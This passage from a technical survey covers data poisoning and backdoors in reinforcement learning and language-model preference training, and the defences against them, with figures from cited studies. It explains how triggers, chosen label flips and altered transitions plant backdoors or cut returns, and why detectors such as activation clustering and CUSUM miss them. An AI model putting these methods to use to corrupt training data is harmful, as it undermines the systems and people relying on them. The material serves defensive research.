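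Clipping alone doesn't make training differentially private, because a record's small effects can add up over thousands of steps, and a small shift can reverse a close decision. The noise hides these shifts. With σ = 2, adding a record moves the sum of the gradients by at most C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2C, so the possible results with and without the record overlap heavily. Random batches also help, because if each batch contains 32 of 2 million transitions, a given transition appears in only one batch in 62,500 on average.

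Clipping gradients and adding noise to them regularises the model, since it stops the model from fitting a few records closely. The stability guarantee for L2 penalties requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, but clipping and noise give a guarantee for neural networks as well.

### More false records, weaker guarantees

Each record an attacker changes can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so changing k records can multiply it by up to e^(kε). In the parcel example, ten changed records could raise the share of training runs that end in a locker policy from 5% to 13.6%, and 23 could raise it to almost 50%.

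The allowance δ grows as well. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives its value for k changes as

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1, ten changes multiply δ by 16 and fifty multiply it by about 1,400.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu express the same limit as a cost to the attacker, such as the average squared distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants. When δ is zero, dividing this cost by τ takes at least

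(1/ε) · log τ

changed records. With ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least seven. The attacker can never reduce it to zero, although with a positive δ a finite number of changes might be enough.

The researchers also designed attacks on two simpler kinds of private training. One adds a random term to the loss, and the other trains normally and then adds noise to the finished weights. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical bounds allow, so either the bounds are loose or better attacks exist.

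### Tests on classifiers

Poisoned records tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and their gradients point in different directions. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), clipping counters the difference in length, and noise reduces the difference in direction. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested clipping and noise separately on several classifiers. A low clipping limit made a targeted attack much less successful, even without noise. However, training without noise has no privacy guarantee, so this result covers only the attack tested.

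Noise also makes the model less accurate. *Witches' Brew* (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with poisoned images that were distributed like clean ones and made up 4% of the training set. Enough noise to push the attack's success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy by over 20%.

### Fifty randomly trained policies

Liu and colleagues offer separate guarantees for changed transitions and changed trajectories. They use the procedure above for transitions and adapt a method from federated learning for trajectories. At each step, the learner draws a random set of trajectories and trains a separate copy of the current policy on each one. It clips the overall change in each copy's weights, averages the clipped changes and adds noise. The clipping limit therefore caps a trajectory's influence on each step, even if the trajectory contains a thousand false transitions.

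They train 50 policies, each with its own random noise. To choose from a list of actions, the policies vote, as in COPA, but here every policy may have learned from every false record. The votes serve to estimate how often random training would favour each action. If p₁ is the probability for the most popular action and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up, the choice is safe when

e^(−ε) · p₁ > e^ε · p₂

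where ε is the value for the chosen number of changes and δ is zero.

Fifty votes give only rough estimates of these probabilities. With three possible actions and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that p₁ is at least 85% and p₂ at most 15%, which certifies the action for ε up to 0.87. A unanimous vote of 500 policies would raise this limit to 2.06. Training more policies can increase the certified poisoning size, but it takes proportionally more computation.

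### A lower bound on return

The method also bounds the average return without COPA's search through possible trajectories. Suppose returns lie between 0 and b. The average return after clean training, J, is then

J = ∫₀ᵇ P(training produces a policy with return above t) dt

Differential privacy applies to the probability at each value of t. Poisoning can lower a probability P to no less than e^(−ε)(P − δ), so adding up over all values of t gives

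return after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

When δ is negligible, this guarantees at least half the clean return if ε is at most 0.69, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. If each changed trajectory adds 0.01 to ε, that guarantee holds for up to 69 changed trajectories. At ε = 2, only 14% of the clean return is guaranteed. A larger δ can matter when the maximum return, b, is far above the average, J. With b = 100, J = 10 and δ = 1%, the term bδ removes a tenth of the return before the exponential factor applies.

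Negative returns weaken the guarantee, because poisoning may make bad outcomes more common and good ones rarer. Suppose 95% of clean training runs produce a parcel robot that earns 7, and 5% produce one that enters the stairwell and earns −13, for an average of 6. With ε = 0.69 and δ = 0, the positive part of that average can fall from 6.65 to 3.33, and the negative part can double in size from 0.65 to 1.3. The guaranteed average return is therefore about 2, a third of the clean average.

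The inequality also applies in reverse, so if policies trained on a possibly poisoned dataset earn an average of J, policies trained on clean data would have earned an average of at most e^ε · J + bδ.

The bound applies to random environments and continuous actions, neither of which COPA's search can handle. But a defender still has to measure J in a clean environment. Liu and colleagues ran ten episodes with each of the 50 policies.

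### Comparison with COPA

Liu and colleagues trained their own version of COPA, with 50 parts and votes from the current state only. The table gives the results for DQN. The last two columns show the average number of changed transitions or trajectories an action withstood.

| Environment | Method | Average return | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | None | None |
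| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | None | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | None | None |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | None | 6.6 |

On Freeway, noisy training at noise level 2 earns about the same return as COPA and certifies almost six times as many trajectories. Both methods earn a little under a fifth less return than training without noise.

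The choice between noisy training and COPA is harder on Breakout. At noise level 1, noisy training earns a higher return, but COPA certifies twice as many trajectories. At level 1.5, the returns are similar and noisy training certifies only one more trajectory on average. At level 2, it certifies many more than COPA, but its return is 30% lower than without noise. The same noise reduces C51's return far more, from 389.3 to 102.7.

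COPA's disadvantage is probably larger than its figures show, because COPA counts a replaced trajectory as two changes. If Liu and colleagues kept that rule, COPA's average of 10.1 on Freeway covers only five replacements.

The large certificates also depend on how the defender measures privacy. *Rényi differential privacy* limits a kind of average over possible outcomes, controlled by a parameter α, and keeps closer track of how privacy loss builds up over many training steps. Its bound on the return is

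e^(−ε) · J · (J/b)^(1/(α − 1))

The table uses this version. With the (ε, δ) version and noise level 2, the average for DQN falls from 58.7 trajectories to 0.7 on Freeway, and from 16.9 to 0.08 on Breakout. The (ε, δ) formula is simpler and helps explain the guarantee, but it certified almost nothing in these tests.

### What the percentages count

Liu and colleagues report that their policies keep at least half their return when 7.17% of the Freeway data or 2.05% of the Breakout data is poisoned. They give COPA's figures as 0.008% for Freeway and 0.0075% for Breakout. Their Freeway figure appears to be about 900 times COPA's.

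Most of this gap comes from the sizes of the datasets. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories. COPA's 0.008% would be less than a tenth of a trajectory there, so it makes sense only for Wu and colleagues' dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it is about ten. On Breakout, the percentages correspond to about 75 of 3,648 trajectories for noisy training and 16 of 209,049 for COPA. Noisy training's advantage in number of trajectories is therefore about sevenfold on Freeway and fivefold on Breakout, or roughly twice that if COPA's figures count each replacement as two changes.

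Even these numbers come from different kinds of guarantee. COPA's guarantee covers one specific run of limited length, up to 400 steps on Freeway, where the highest return it could certify was 5. The guarantee from noisy training covers the average return over full 2,000-step episodes. That is more useful for judging a policy's overall performance, but COPA's bound holds with certainty for the run it covers.

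The 7.17% is also a percentage of whole trajectories. For the same guaranteed return, Liu and colleagues could certify about ten times as many changed transitions as trajectories. On Freeway that would be roughly 700 of 2 million transitions, or 0.035%. An attacker who altered one transition in every trajectory would exceed both limits with only 976 changes.

### How certain the guarantees are

Liu and colleagues state their results with 99.9% confidence. They calculate a lower limit for the return J from 500 test episodes, and this limit can be below the measured average by up to 8.7% of the maximum return. This margin assumes that the episodes are independent, but each of the 50 policies played ten of them. If only the policies count as independent, the same formula gives a margin of 28%, so the published bounds may be too optimistic.

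The return guarantee also applies to an average over all the policies that random training could produce, so a single policy may fall below it. The action guarantee covers the action that random training would most often favour, but 50 policies trained on poisoned data could still vote for a different one by chance.

### HalfCheetah and tests under attack

HalfCheetah has continuous actions, so Liu and colleagues certified only the return. They trained with IQL on 2,000 trajectories. The average return was 96.5 with ordinary training and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels 1, 2 and 3. This loss of 6% to 14% is smaller than on Freeway.

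They then attacked the policies trained at noise level 2. In some trajectories, they either replaced every reward with a random number between −1 and 1 or reversed its sign. The table shows the results of 150 runs for each attack.

| Attack | Trajectories poisoned | Average return | Lowest return | Certified average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 10% | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
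| Reversed rewards | 10% | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 20% | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

Even the lowest return in each test was well above the certified average. Liu and colleagues say this is because the certificate must hold under the worst possible attack. But the attacks they tested were fairly weak. They did not adapt to the defence, and they changed only rewards, which was the type of adversarial corruption that harmed IQL least in Yang and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues did not run the same attacks on IQL without noise, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from their defence.

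## Targeted poisoning and backdoors

The attacks that Liu and colleagues tested on HalfCheetah lowered the average return, so a defender could have noticed the damage by running the trained policy. A backdoor causes no noticeable drop until its trigger appears, so a defence can keep the average return high and still leave a backdoor in place.

### Why a backdoor is easy to miss and easy to learn

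Suppose a poisoned parcel robot earns 7 on an ordinary run, but enters the stairwell and earns −13 whenever a sticker is on the hall wall. If one run in 1,000 has a sticker, the average return is 6.98 instead of 7. A test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of including no sticker.

The planted behaviour doesn't have to conflict with the clean data. Suppose the robot learns by behaviour cloning from 1,000 records of the hall. In 995 it goes forward, and in the other five, the only ones with a sticker in view, it turns into the stairwell. Those five are the only evidence about what to do when there is a sticker, and a neural network can fit them without fitting the other 995 any worse. If all the records looked alike, the five would contradict the rest, and a policy that takes its most likely action would go forward.

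### Experiments on games and driving

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in reinforcement learning policies for six Atari games by interfering during training. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make the policies take one chosen action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present. An untargeted backdoor, which made the policy act at random, needed more poisoning.

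The table shows the average number of states before the player lost a life in Breakout.

| Policy | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 613 | 723 |
| One chosen action, attacker can alter actions in training | 660 | 24 |
| One chosen action, attacker can't alter actions | 621 | 26 |
| Random actions | 741 | 20 |

The differences without the trigger are small compared with the variation between runs, so this measure wouldn't have revealed the backdoors.

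Behaviour cloning is vulnerable too, even if every recorded action is correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a simulated racing car on demonstrations in which 2.31% of the images contained a trigger. All of these images came from moments when the demonstrator accelerated. The poisoned policies had an average return of 839, compared with 841 for clean data, but the trigger made them accelerate 96% of the time. A policy trained on clean data accelerated in 31% of the same tests.

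The damage depended heavily on when the trigger appeared. With up to 100 triggered steps, random timing lowered the average return from 833 to 795. When the attacker chose the moments, it fell to −4,732, with a standard error of 1,179. A less visible trigger gave a smaller fall, from 858 to 577. Some moments matter far more than others, as with the bottleneck states in COPA, so a test that shows the trigger at random times can also underestimate the danger.

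### Defences borrowed from classifiers

Kiourti and colleagues tried two methods for detecting backdoors in classifiers. One, *activation clustering*, examines a network's internal responses to inputs that produce the same output, to find a separate group of poisoned ones. It failed on the Breakout policy because the poisoned states were too rare to form their own group, and the policy seemed to choose the same action for two different legitimate reasons, so the clean states already formed two groups. Even when poisoned states made up 10% of the sample, they fell inside one of the clean groups. Dividing the sample into three groups separated them, but a defender who didn't already know which states were poisoned would have had no reason to choose three.

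*Neural Cleanse* searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards a particular output, and doesn't need the training data. It found something close to the real trigger when the backdoor had one target action, but not when the backdoor caused random actions. Another method, which removes unusual training examples and then retrains, is hard to apply to policies that learn by trial and error, because retraining could expose the policy to the attacker's environment again.

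These results are from 2019, and researchers have since proposed detection methods designed for reinforcement learning. But Kalra and colleagues tested no defences and list detecting and removing backdoors in cloned policies as future work.

### Altered data that doesn't look unusual

Two other attacks have no trigger and do lower the average return. They test the assumption that poisoned records stand out.

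Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, targeted rare sequences of decisions, where a policy has few examples to learn from. If each action in a sequence can be up to C times as common under the desired policy as in the data, a sequence of l steps can be up to C^l times as common, which is 32 times for C = 2 and five steps. Their upper bound on the Q-function's error grows by the same factor, although the actual error may be much smaller.

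Researchers altered 1% of the data in three locomotion tasks and a driving task, changing states and actions by at most about 5% of their size. The average return fell by 83%, or by 90% if the attacker first trained a policy to help choose the records. Three of the four learning methods, CQL, BEAR and BCQ, had safeguards against straying from the data. BEAR and BCQ do this by keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour. None of the three limited the loss clearly better than behaviour cloning. An anomaly detector found only a quarter of the poisoned records, and about 92% of the records it flagged were clean.

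These losses are surprisingly large. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adversarial changes to 30% of the transitions lowered behaviour cloning's score by only 13% on average. Choosing the records carefully may explain part of the difference, but an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked *world models*, which predict the next state so that an agent can plan ahead. Each model had trained on a million clean transitions, then on 5,000 more, 10% of which the attacker had altered. The attacker knew the model's weights and changed only the recorded next states. Across 12 tasks, the average return fell by 4% to 25%. In two tasks, random changes did more harm than the planned attack.

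The researchers tested two defences, neither of which worked:

- *CUSUM* adds up small prediction errors along a trajectory and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. On a task that involved pushing an object, its detection score was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.864 against a version of the attack that made less effort to hide.
- *TRIM* discards the transitions that a reference model predicts worst, in this case a fifth of them. On a walking task it made the damage worse, perhaps because it discarded clean transitions and kept poisoned ones.

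### How the earlier defences apply to backdoors

In the sticker example, the policy can fit all 1,000 records, so after training the false ones have no large errors for the Huber loss to limit. Giving them less weight wouldn't change the best fit either, because no other records show what to do near a sticker. The Q-functions in an ensemble trained on the same data could all learn the planted behaviour and not disagree about it.

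A divergence penalty could even strengthen the backdoor. The recorded behaviour was to enter the stairwell whenever a sticker was in view, so a policy that stays close to the data will do the same. Pessimism based on record counts has a similar problem. The data contain five records of entering the stairwell near a sticker and none of going forward near one, so going forward gets the larger deduction. Complexity penalties may weaken the response to a faint trigger, but Granziol and Flynn found that a backdoor could survive even when its response shrank.

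Voting certificates still hold, but the defender must calculate them for states that contain the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds 12 trajectories to the data for an ensemble of 50 subpolicies, and each one plants the backdoor in a different subpolicy. Without a sticker, all 50 vote to go forward, and the decision tolerates 25 changes. With a sticker, the vote is 38 to 12, and the decision tolerates only 13. This still covers the 12 added trajectories, so the robot goes forward, as it would have after training on clean data.

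A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run this check in advance, but the ensemble could compute the certificate at every step during deployment and stop the robot when the vote is too close. COPA's lower bound on the return is less useful here, because its search won't include a sticker unless the simulator contains one.

Differentially private training also keeps its guarantee against backdoors, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. In the earlier example, 23 changed records could make an outcome at most ten times as likely, so a backdoor that appears by chance in one clean training run in 1,000 could appear in at most one poisoned run in 100. The bound on average return doesn't give the same protection if the defender measured it in an environment without the trigger.

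### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor changes as the dataset grows. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number needed stayed nearly the same, although the largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

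If 100 poisoned documents were enough for an attack, for example, they would make up 0.01% of a million documents but only 0.0002% of 43 million. A test in which 0.01% poison did no harm to a small model therefore wouldn't show that the same percentage was safe for a larger one. A proven guarantee that covers a fixed fraction of the dataset remains valid, and it covers more documents as the dataset grows. But many defences have no such guarantee, and those that look for groups of suspicious records may do worse as the poison becomes rarer.

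More clean data doesn't help bagging with full-size resamples, but partition ensembles may do better. If each model needs m poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, however much clean data it has, an attacker would need about 25m poisoned documents to control half of 50 models. This would fit the earlier result for 20 copies of OLMo-1B, but it is an extrapolation, and an attack designed to defeat an ensemble might need a different number.

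The attack by Hu and colleagues did not follow this pattern. It became weaker when they kept the number of altered transitions fixed and added more clean ones. This may be because clean data about similar situations counteracted the false transitions, whereas a trigger can create situations that the clean data doesn't cover.

### Environments where changing rewards is costly

An attacker who can alter only rewards has less freedom. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies environments in which forcing a chosen policy always requires large changes to the rewards. The learner works by trial and error in a linear Markov decision process, and the attacker changes rewards as they arrive. An environment counts as vulnerable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in almost every episode while the total change to the rewards grows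 more slowly than the number of episodes.

Their test checks whether false rewards can make the target action better than every alternative, by some positive margin, in each state the target policy visits, without changing the rewards for the target actions themselves. If they can, the attacker has to alter rewards only when the learner tries something else, which happens less and less often. If they can't, the total tampering required grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defence.

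For example, suppose a robot can move slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its learner models reward as a linear function of speed. If medium speed is halfway between the other two, its estimated reward must also be halfway between theirs. It can't be higher than both, so no linear reward function makes medium speed the only best choice.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on learned linear approximations of three control tasks, using 100 predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust for each task. Attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the vulnerable group and failed on 88% to 95% of the robust group, depending on the task and the measure. Approximations of the same task could fall into either group, and the researchers claim no guarantee for the original, non-linear tasks. The result also doesn't rule out successful attacks on the robust group by an attacker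 who can alter a fixed share of all the rewards, since the number they can alter grows with the number of episodes. Nor does it cover attackers who can add a trigger to what the policy observes.

### Reversing a known attack

A defender who knows the attacker's method can use it to work out what the true rewards might have been. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* does this for the attack described earlier, which changes the rewards as little as possible.

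Suppose an attacker wants the parcel robot to prefer the locker by a margin of 0.5. The cheapest way is to raise the locker's reward by 0.7 and lower each of the four office rewards by 0.7. The locker then seems to be worth 4.7 and the office route 4.2. A defender who knows the margin sees a gap of exactly 0.5 and suspects an attack, but doesn't know the size of the change, α. If the robot goes to the office with probability p, its true average return is

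4.7 − 0.5p + α(5p − 1)

If p is below 0.2, a large α could make this return extremely low. The defender therefore sets p to 0.2, which gives a return of 4.6 for any α. This is better than the 4 the robot would earn by always using the locker, but far below the 7 it could earn with the true rewards. In general, the defence guarantees that the true return is at least as high as the return calculated from the poisoned rewards.

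The guarantee requires an upper limit on the margin. If the defender assumed the margin was at most 0.3, a gap of 0.5 would look natural and the defence would output the attacker's policy. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by making larger changes. Setting the limit too high can lower the return when the data are clean, because an ordinary gap may look like an attack.

In simulations with 9 and 18 states, the defence improved on the attacker's policy whenever the assumed limit was high enough. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because it identifies altered actions by gaps that match the margin almost exactly.

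## Policies trained from human preferences

The defence just described works on recorded rewards, but the data used to train a chatbot often contain no rewards. Instead, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and their choices are used to infer what people value. A *flipped label* marks the worse answer as the better one. It may come from a careless annotator or an attacker, and the defences that work best against random flips can make flips chosen by an attacker more harmful. Nearly all the proofs concern policies that are linear in fixed features, not language models.

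### From comparisons to a policy

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and whose action is the answer. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe two ways to train one on comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), engineers first train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual model of choice, named after Bradley and Terry, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

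σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reward model learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy π then learns to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, which already imitates good answers. Here β is the strength of the divergence penalty, whereas in the earlier formulas a larger β meant a weaker penalty.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The best penalised policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so the difference between two rewards can be written in terms of the policy itself:

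z = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

If A is labelled the winner, DPO minimises −log σ(z). Flipping the label changes this loss to −log σ(−z). A flip changes the reward model's loss in the same way, where z is the difference between the two scores.

### One comparison under three losses

Suppose people prefer A, and the policy has already reached z = 1.39, which gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. Under DPO, a correct label pushes z up with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.8. The push from a flipped label gets stronger as the policy learns the correct preference more firmly.

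*Label smoothing* treats each label as if it had a chance ε of being wrong. Its loss is

(1 − ε) · (−log σ(z)) + ε · (−log σ(−z))

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a *noise-corrected* loss, which subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · (−log σ(z)) − ε · (−log σ(−z))] / (1 − 2ε)

The table shows the pull on z for each loss with ε = 0.1, and the average pull when 10% of the labels are flipped at random.

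| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average with 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.200 | −0.800 | +0.10 |
| Label smoothing | +0.100 | −0.700 | +0.02 |
| Noise-corrected | +0.325 | −0.925 | +0.20 |

The noise-corrected loss restores the average pull of clean labels, 0.2, but label smoothing doesn't. Smoothing keeps the policy from becoming too confident, and with these flipped labels the policy would settle at an 82% chance for A, even though everyone prefers A.

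However, the correction gives each flipped label more influence. Flipping one label changes the pull by 1 under DPO, by 0.8 under label smoothing and by 1.25 under the noise-corrected loss. With ε = 0.3, the change under the noise-corrected loss rises to 2.5. If the flips are random, this does no harm on average, because the correct labels gain influence too.

### Random flips at a known rate

For a policy with d parameters and n comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the noise-corrected loss has an error of at most order

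(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Keeping the error constant therefore takes about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 times as much at 30%, and 100 times as much at 45%. The proof applies to *log-linear* policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. Extending the result to a bound on lost reward also requires the starting model's answers to cover those features well.

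Chowdhury and colleagues tested the noise-corrected loss on film reviews and on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with labels flipped at random. DPO got much worse at high flip rates, and the noise-corrected loss held up better than both DPO and label smoothing. Their theory assumes that the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

### What the divergence penalty limits

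The penalty in RLHF and DPO limits how far training can move the policy from the starting model, whether the comparisons are right or wrong. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B, but flipped labels cause a reward model to score B one point above A, and the starting model gives the two answers equally often. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained policy chooses B over A 73% of the time. With β = 5, this falls to 55%, but no value of β makes A the more likely answer. If the reward model had correctly scored A one point above B, β = 5 would have limited A to 55%.

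A strong KL penalty also preserves faults in the starting model. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested this on film reviews by adding poor text from an unrefined model, GPT-2-large, to the starting model's training data, while keeping the preference comparisons the same. While the policy stayed close to its starting model, DPO earned less reward from the poorer starting model than from the better one. The difference disappeared once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 10.

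### Several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can score an answer by the mean or the minimum of its members' scores. This can stop a policy from exploiting one model's chance overestimate of an unusual answer. But as with Q-functions, the ensemble can't remove an error that all its members learn from the same flipped labels.

Taking the minimum score across reward models also requires a common zero point, because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If one model gives answers A and B scores of 1 and 0 and another gives them 6 and 7, the first model supplies both minimums and the second has no influence. Subtracting each model's average score changes these to 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The minimum is then −0.5 for both answers, which reflects the models' disagreement.

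*Weight averaging* combines several trained reward models into one by averaging their weights, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single model. For linear reward models, the combined model's score equals the mean of the individual models' scores, so it has the same weakness as the mean. Training each model on a separate part of the data only partly helps, because if flipped preference labels corrupt one of five models, the average still includes a fifth of that model's error, which may be large.

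Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data limits the damage more reliably. The proof for partition ensembles also applies to preference comparisons. If the hash that assigns comparisons to parts ignores the label, a comparison with a flipped label stays in the same part and changes at most one vote. Copies of a language model can vote on each token, as the 20 copies of OLMo-1B did, but certifying tokens separately doesn't certify a whole answer, just as certifying actions separately doesn't certify the return.

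### Trimming comparisons that fit badly

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees against an attacker who can alter both the trajectories and the labels in any fraction ε of the comparisons. They study linear Markov decision processes, with people comparing whole trajectories of H steps.

One method first fits a reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that it fits best. It alternates between choosing those comparisons and refitting the model until the fit stops improving. Suppose eight people choose A and two choose B. Trimming 20% of these labels removes the two votes for B, even if they express a real difference of opinion. If all ten people choose A and an attacker flips six of their votes to B, trimming removes some of the four correct labels instead. The guarantee therefore depends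 on other comparisons providing information about the same features.

If the data cover every feature direction well, the method passes the estimated rewards to a robust offline algorithm, such as Zhang and colleagues' value iteration. With weaker coverage, it keeps a set of plausible reward functions and searches for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. It measures each policy against a reference policy because comparisons show only differences in reward.

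The table shows how the bound on lost return depends on ε, leaving out constants and the effects of H and the number of features d.

| What the data must cover | Dependence on ε | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.09 |
| Directions that matter for a good policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| The same, plus that policy's average features | √ε | 0.10 |

Mandal and colleagues call the dependence in the first row almost linear, which is true as ε approaches zero. But when ε is 1%, the additional factor is about 8.6, so the advantage over √ε is small. The fourth root appears because the search depends on how a change in the rewards would affect the best achievable return. An existing offline algorithm supplies only approximate returns, and estimating the slope of this relationship from them magnifies their errors. For the last row, the researchers designed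 an algorithm that also estimates the slope.

The difference also affects computing time. With ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, the fourth-root method would need about three trillion runs of the offline algorithm, ignoring constants. All three versions require the defender to know ε. The experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world, and Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

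### How many labels an attacker has to flip

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can push the policy in a consistent direction, whereas random flips partly cancel out. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses such attacks on log-linear policies trained with DPO. Flipping a label shifts the training gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. This shift stays the same throughout training, so an attacker can calculate it in advance. The attack succeeds if the chosen shifts together cancel the gradient that would otherwise move the policy away from the attacker's target.

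This also gives a limit on what the attacker can do. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no shift is longer than 2β. A target policy where the clean gradient has length G therefore takes at least

G/(2β)

flips to reach exactly. With β = 1 and G = 20, that is ten flips. The shifts add up less efficiently if they point in different directions, and if they were all at right angles, the attacker would need at least 100. Yang, Xu and Lai call such limits robustness certificates, but each covers only one target policy, and calculating it requires the clean data.

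Their tests used small subsets of Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of comparisons drawn from Reddit. In one test with 50 comparisons, the attack found the seven flips that would produce the target policy. The resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The researchers had constructed the target by making seven flips, so they knew a successful attack existed. The result shows that the search can find such an attack, but it doesn't show that seven flips would be enough to reach an independently chosen target.

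### Removing the most influential comparisons

The same group proposes a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The length of the shift a flip would cause doesn't depend on the current label, so a defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. *Trimming* removes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these comparisons but reduces their weight. Either version can add an L2 penalty on the distance between the model's trained and starting weights.

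If the dataset has N comparisons and the largest remaining shift has length δ, trimming limits the effect of the surviving flips on the average gradient to

Kδ/(N − K)

The full bound adds the error from discarding clean comparisons. It holds for any choice of K flips, even one made by an attacker who knows the defence, but it doesn't guarantee that trimming does better than ordinary DPO.

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of them. The policy was log-linear, with 384 fixed features from a small language model, and ranked existing answers instead of writing new ones. The table gives its KL divergence from a DPO policy trained on clean data, averaged over prompts with 100 candidate answers each. Lower is better, but the divergence measures closeness to the clean policy, not answer quality. The "largest shifts" attack flips exactly the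 comparisons that trimming removes, while the targeted attack is designed to produce a policy opposite to the clean one. In the clean column, no comparisons are flipped, and the defender knows this.

| Method | Clean | Random flips | Largest shifts | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with L2 penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
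| Trimming with L2 penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The noise-corrected loss was the best defence against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, where it ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO with no defence. The researchers gave it the correct flip rate in both cases. At that rate, each flip has 2.5 times its usual effect on the gradient, which a targeted attacker can exploit. Dr. DPO, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, gives less weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly, but these may be the correctly labelled ones once the policy has learned from the attacker's labels.

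Trimming did very well against the attack on the largest shifts, but that test favours it, since it removed every flipped label. In the targeted attack it removed only 42% of the flipped labels, along with about 28,000 correct ones, and did worse than DPO. Adding the L2 penalty to trimming reduced the divergence to 0.118. Most of this improvement came from the penalty, which gave 0.130 without trimming. WDPO, which the researchers adapted from a method for differences between groups of annotators, did slightly better still.

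These results look less favourable when the policies are compared by their weights. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean policy, with the starting model halfway between them. Yang, Xu and Lai report a distance of 40.3 between the target and the clean policy, so the starting model was about 20.2 from the clean policy. After the targeted attack, trimming with the penalty produced a policy 21.2 from the clean one. By this measure, the defended policy was no closer to the clean policy than the starting model was before any preference training.

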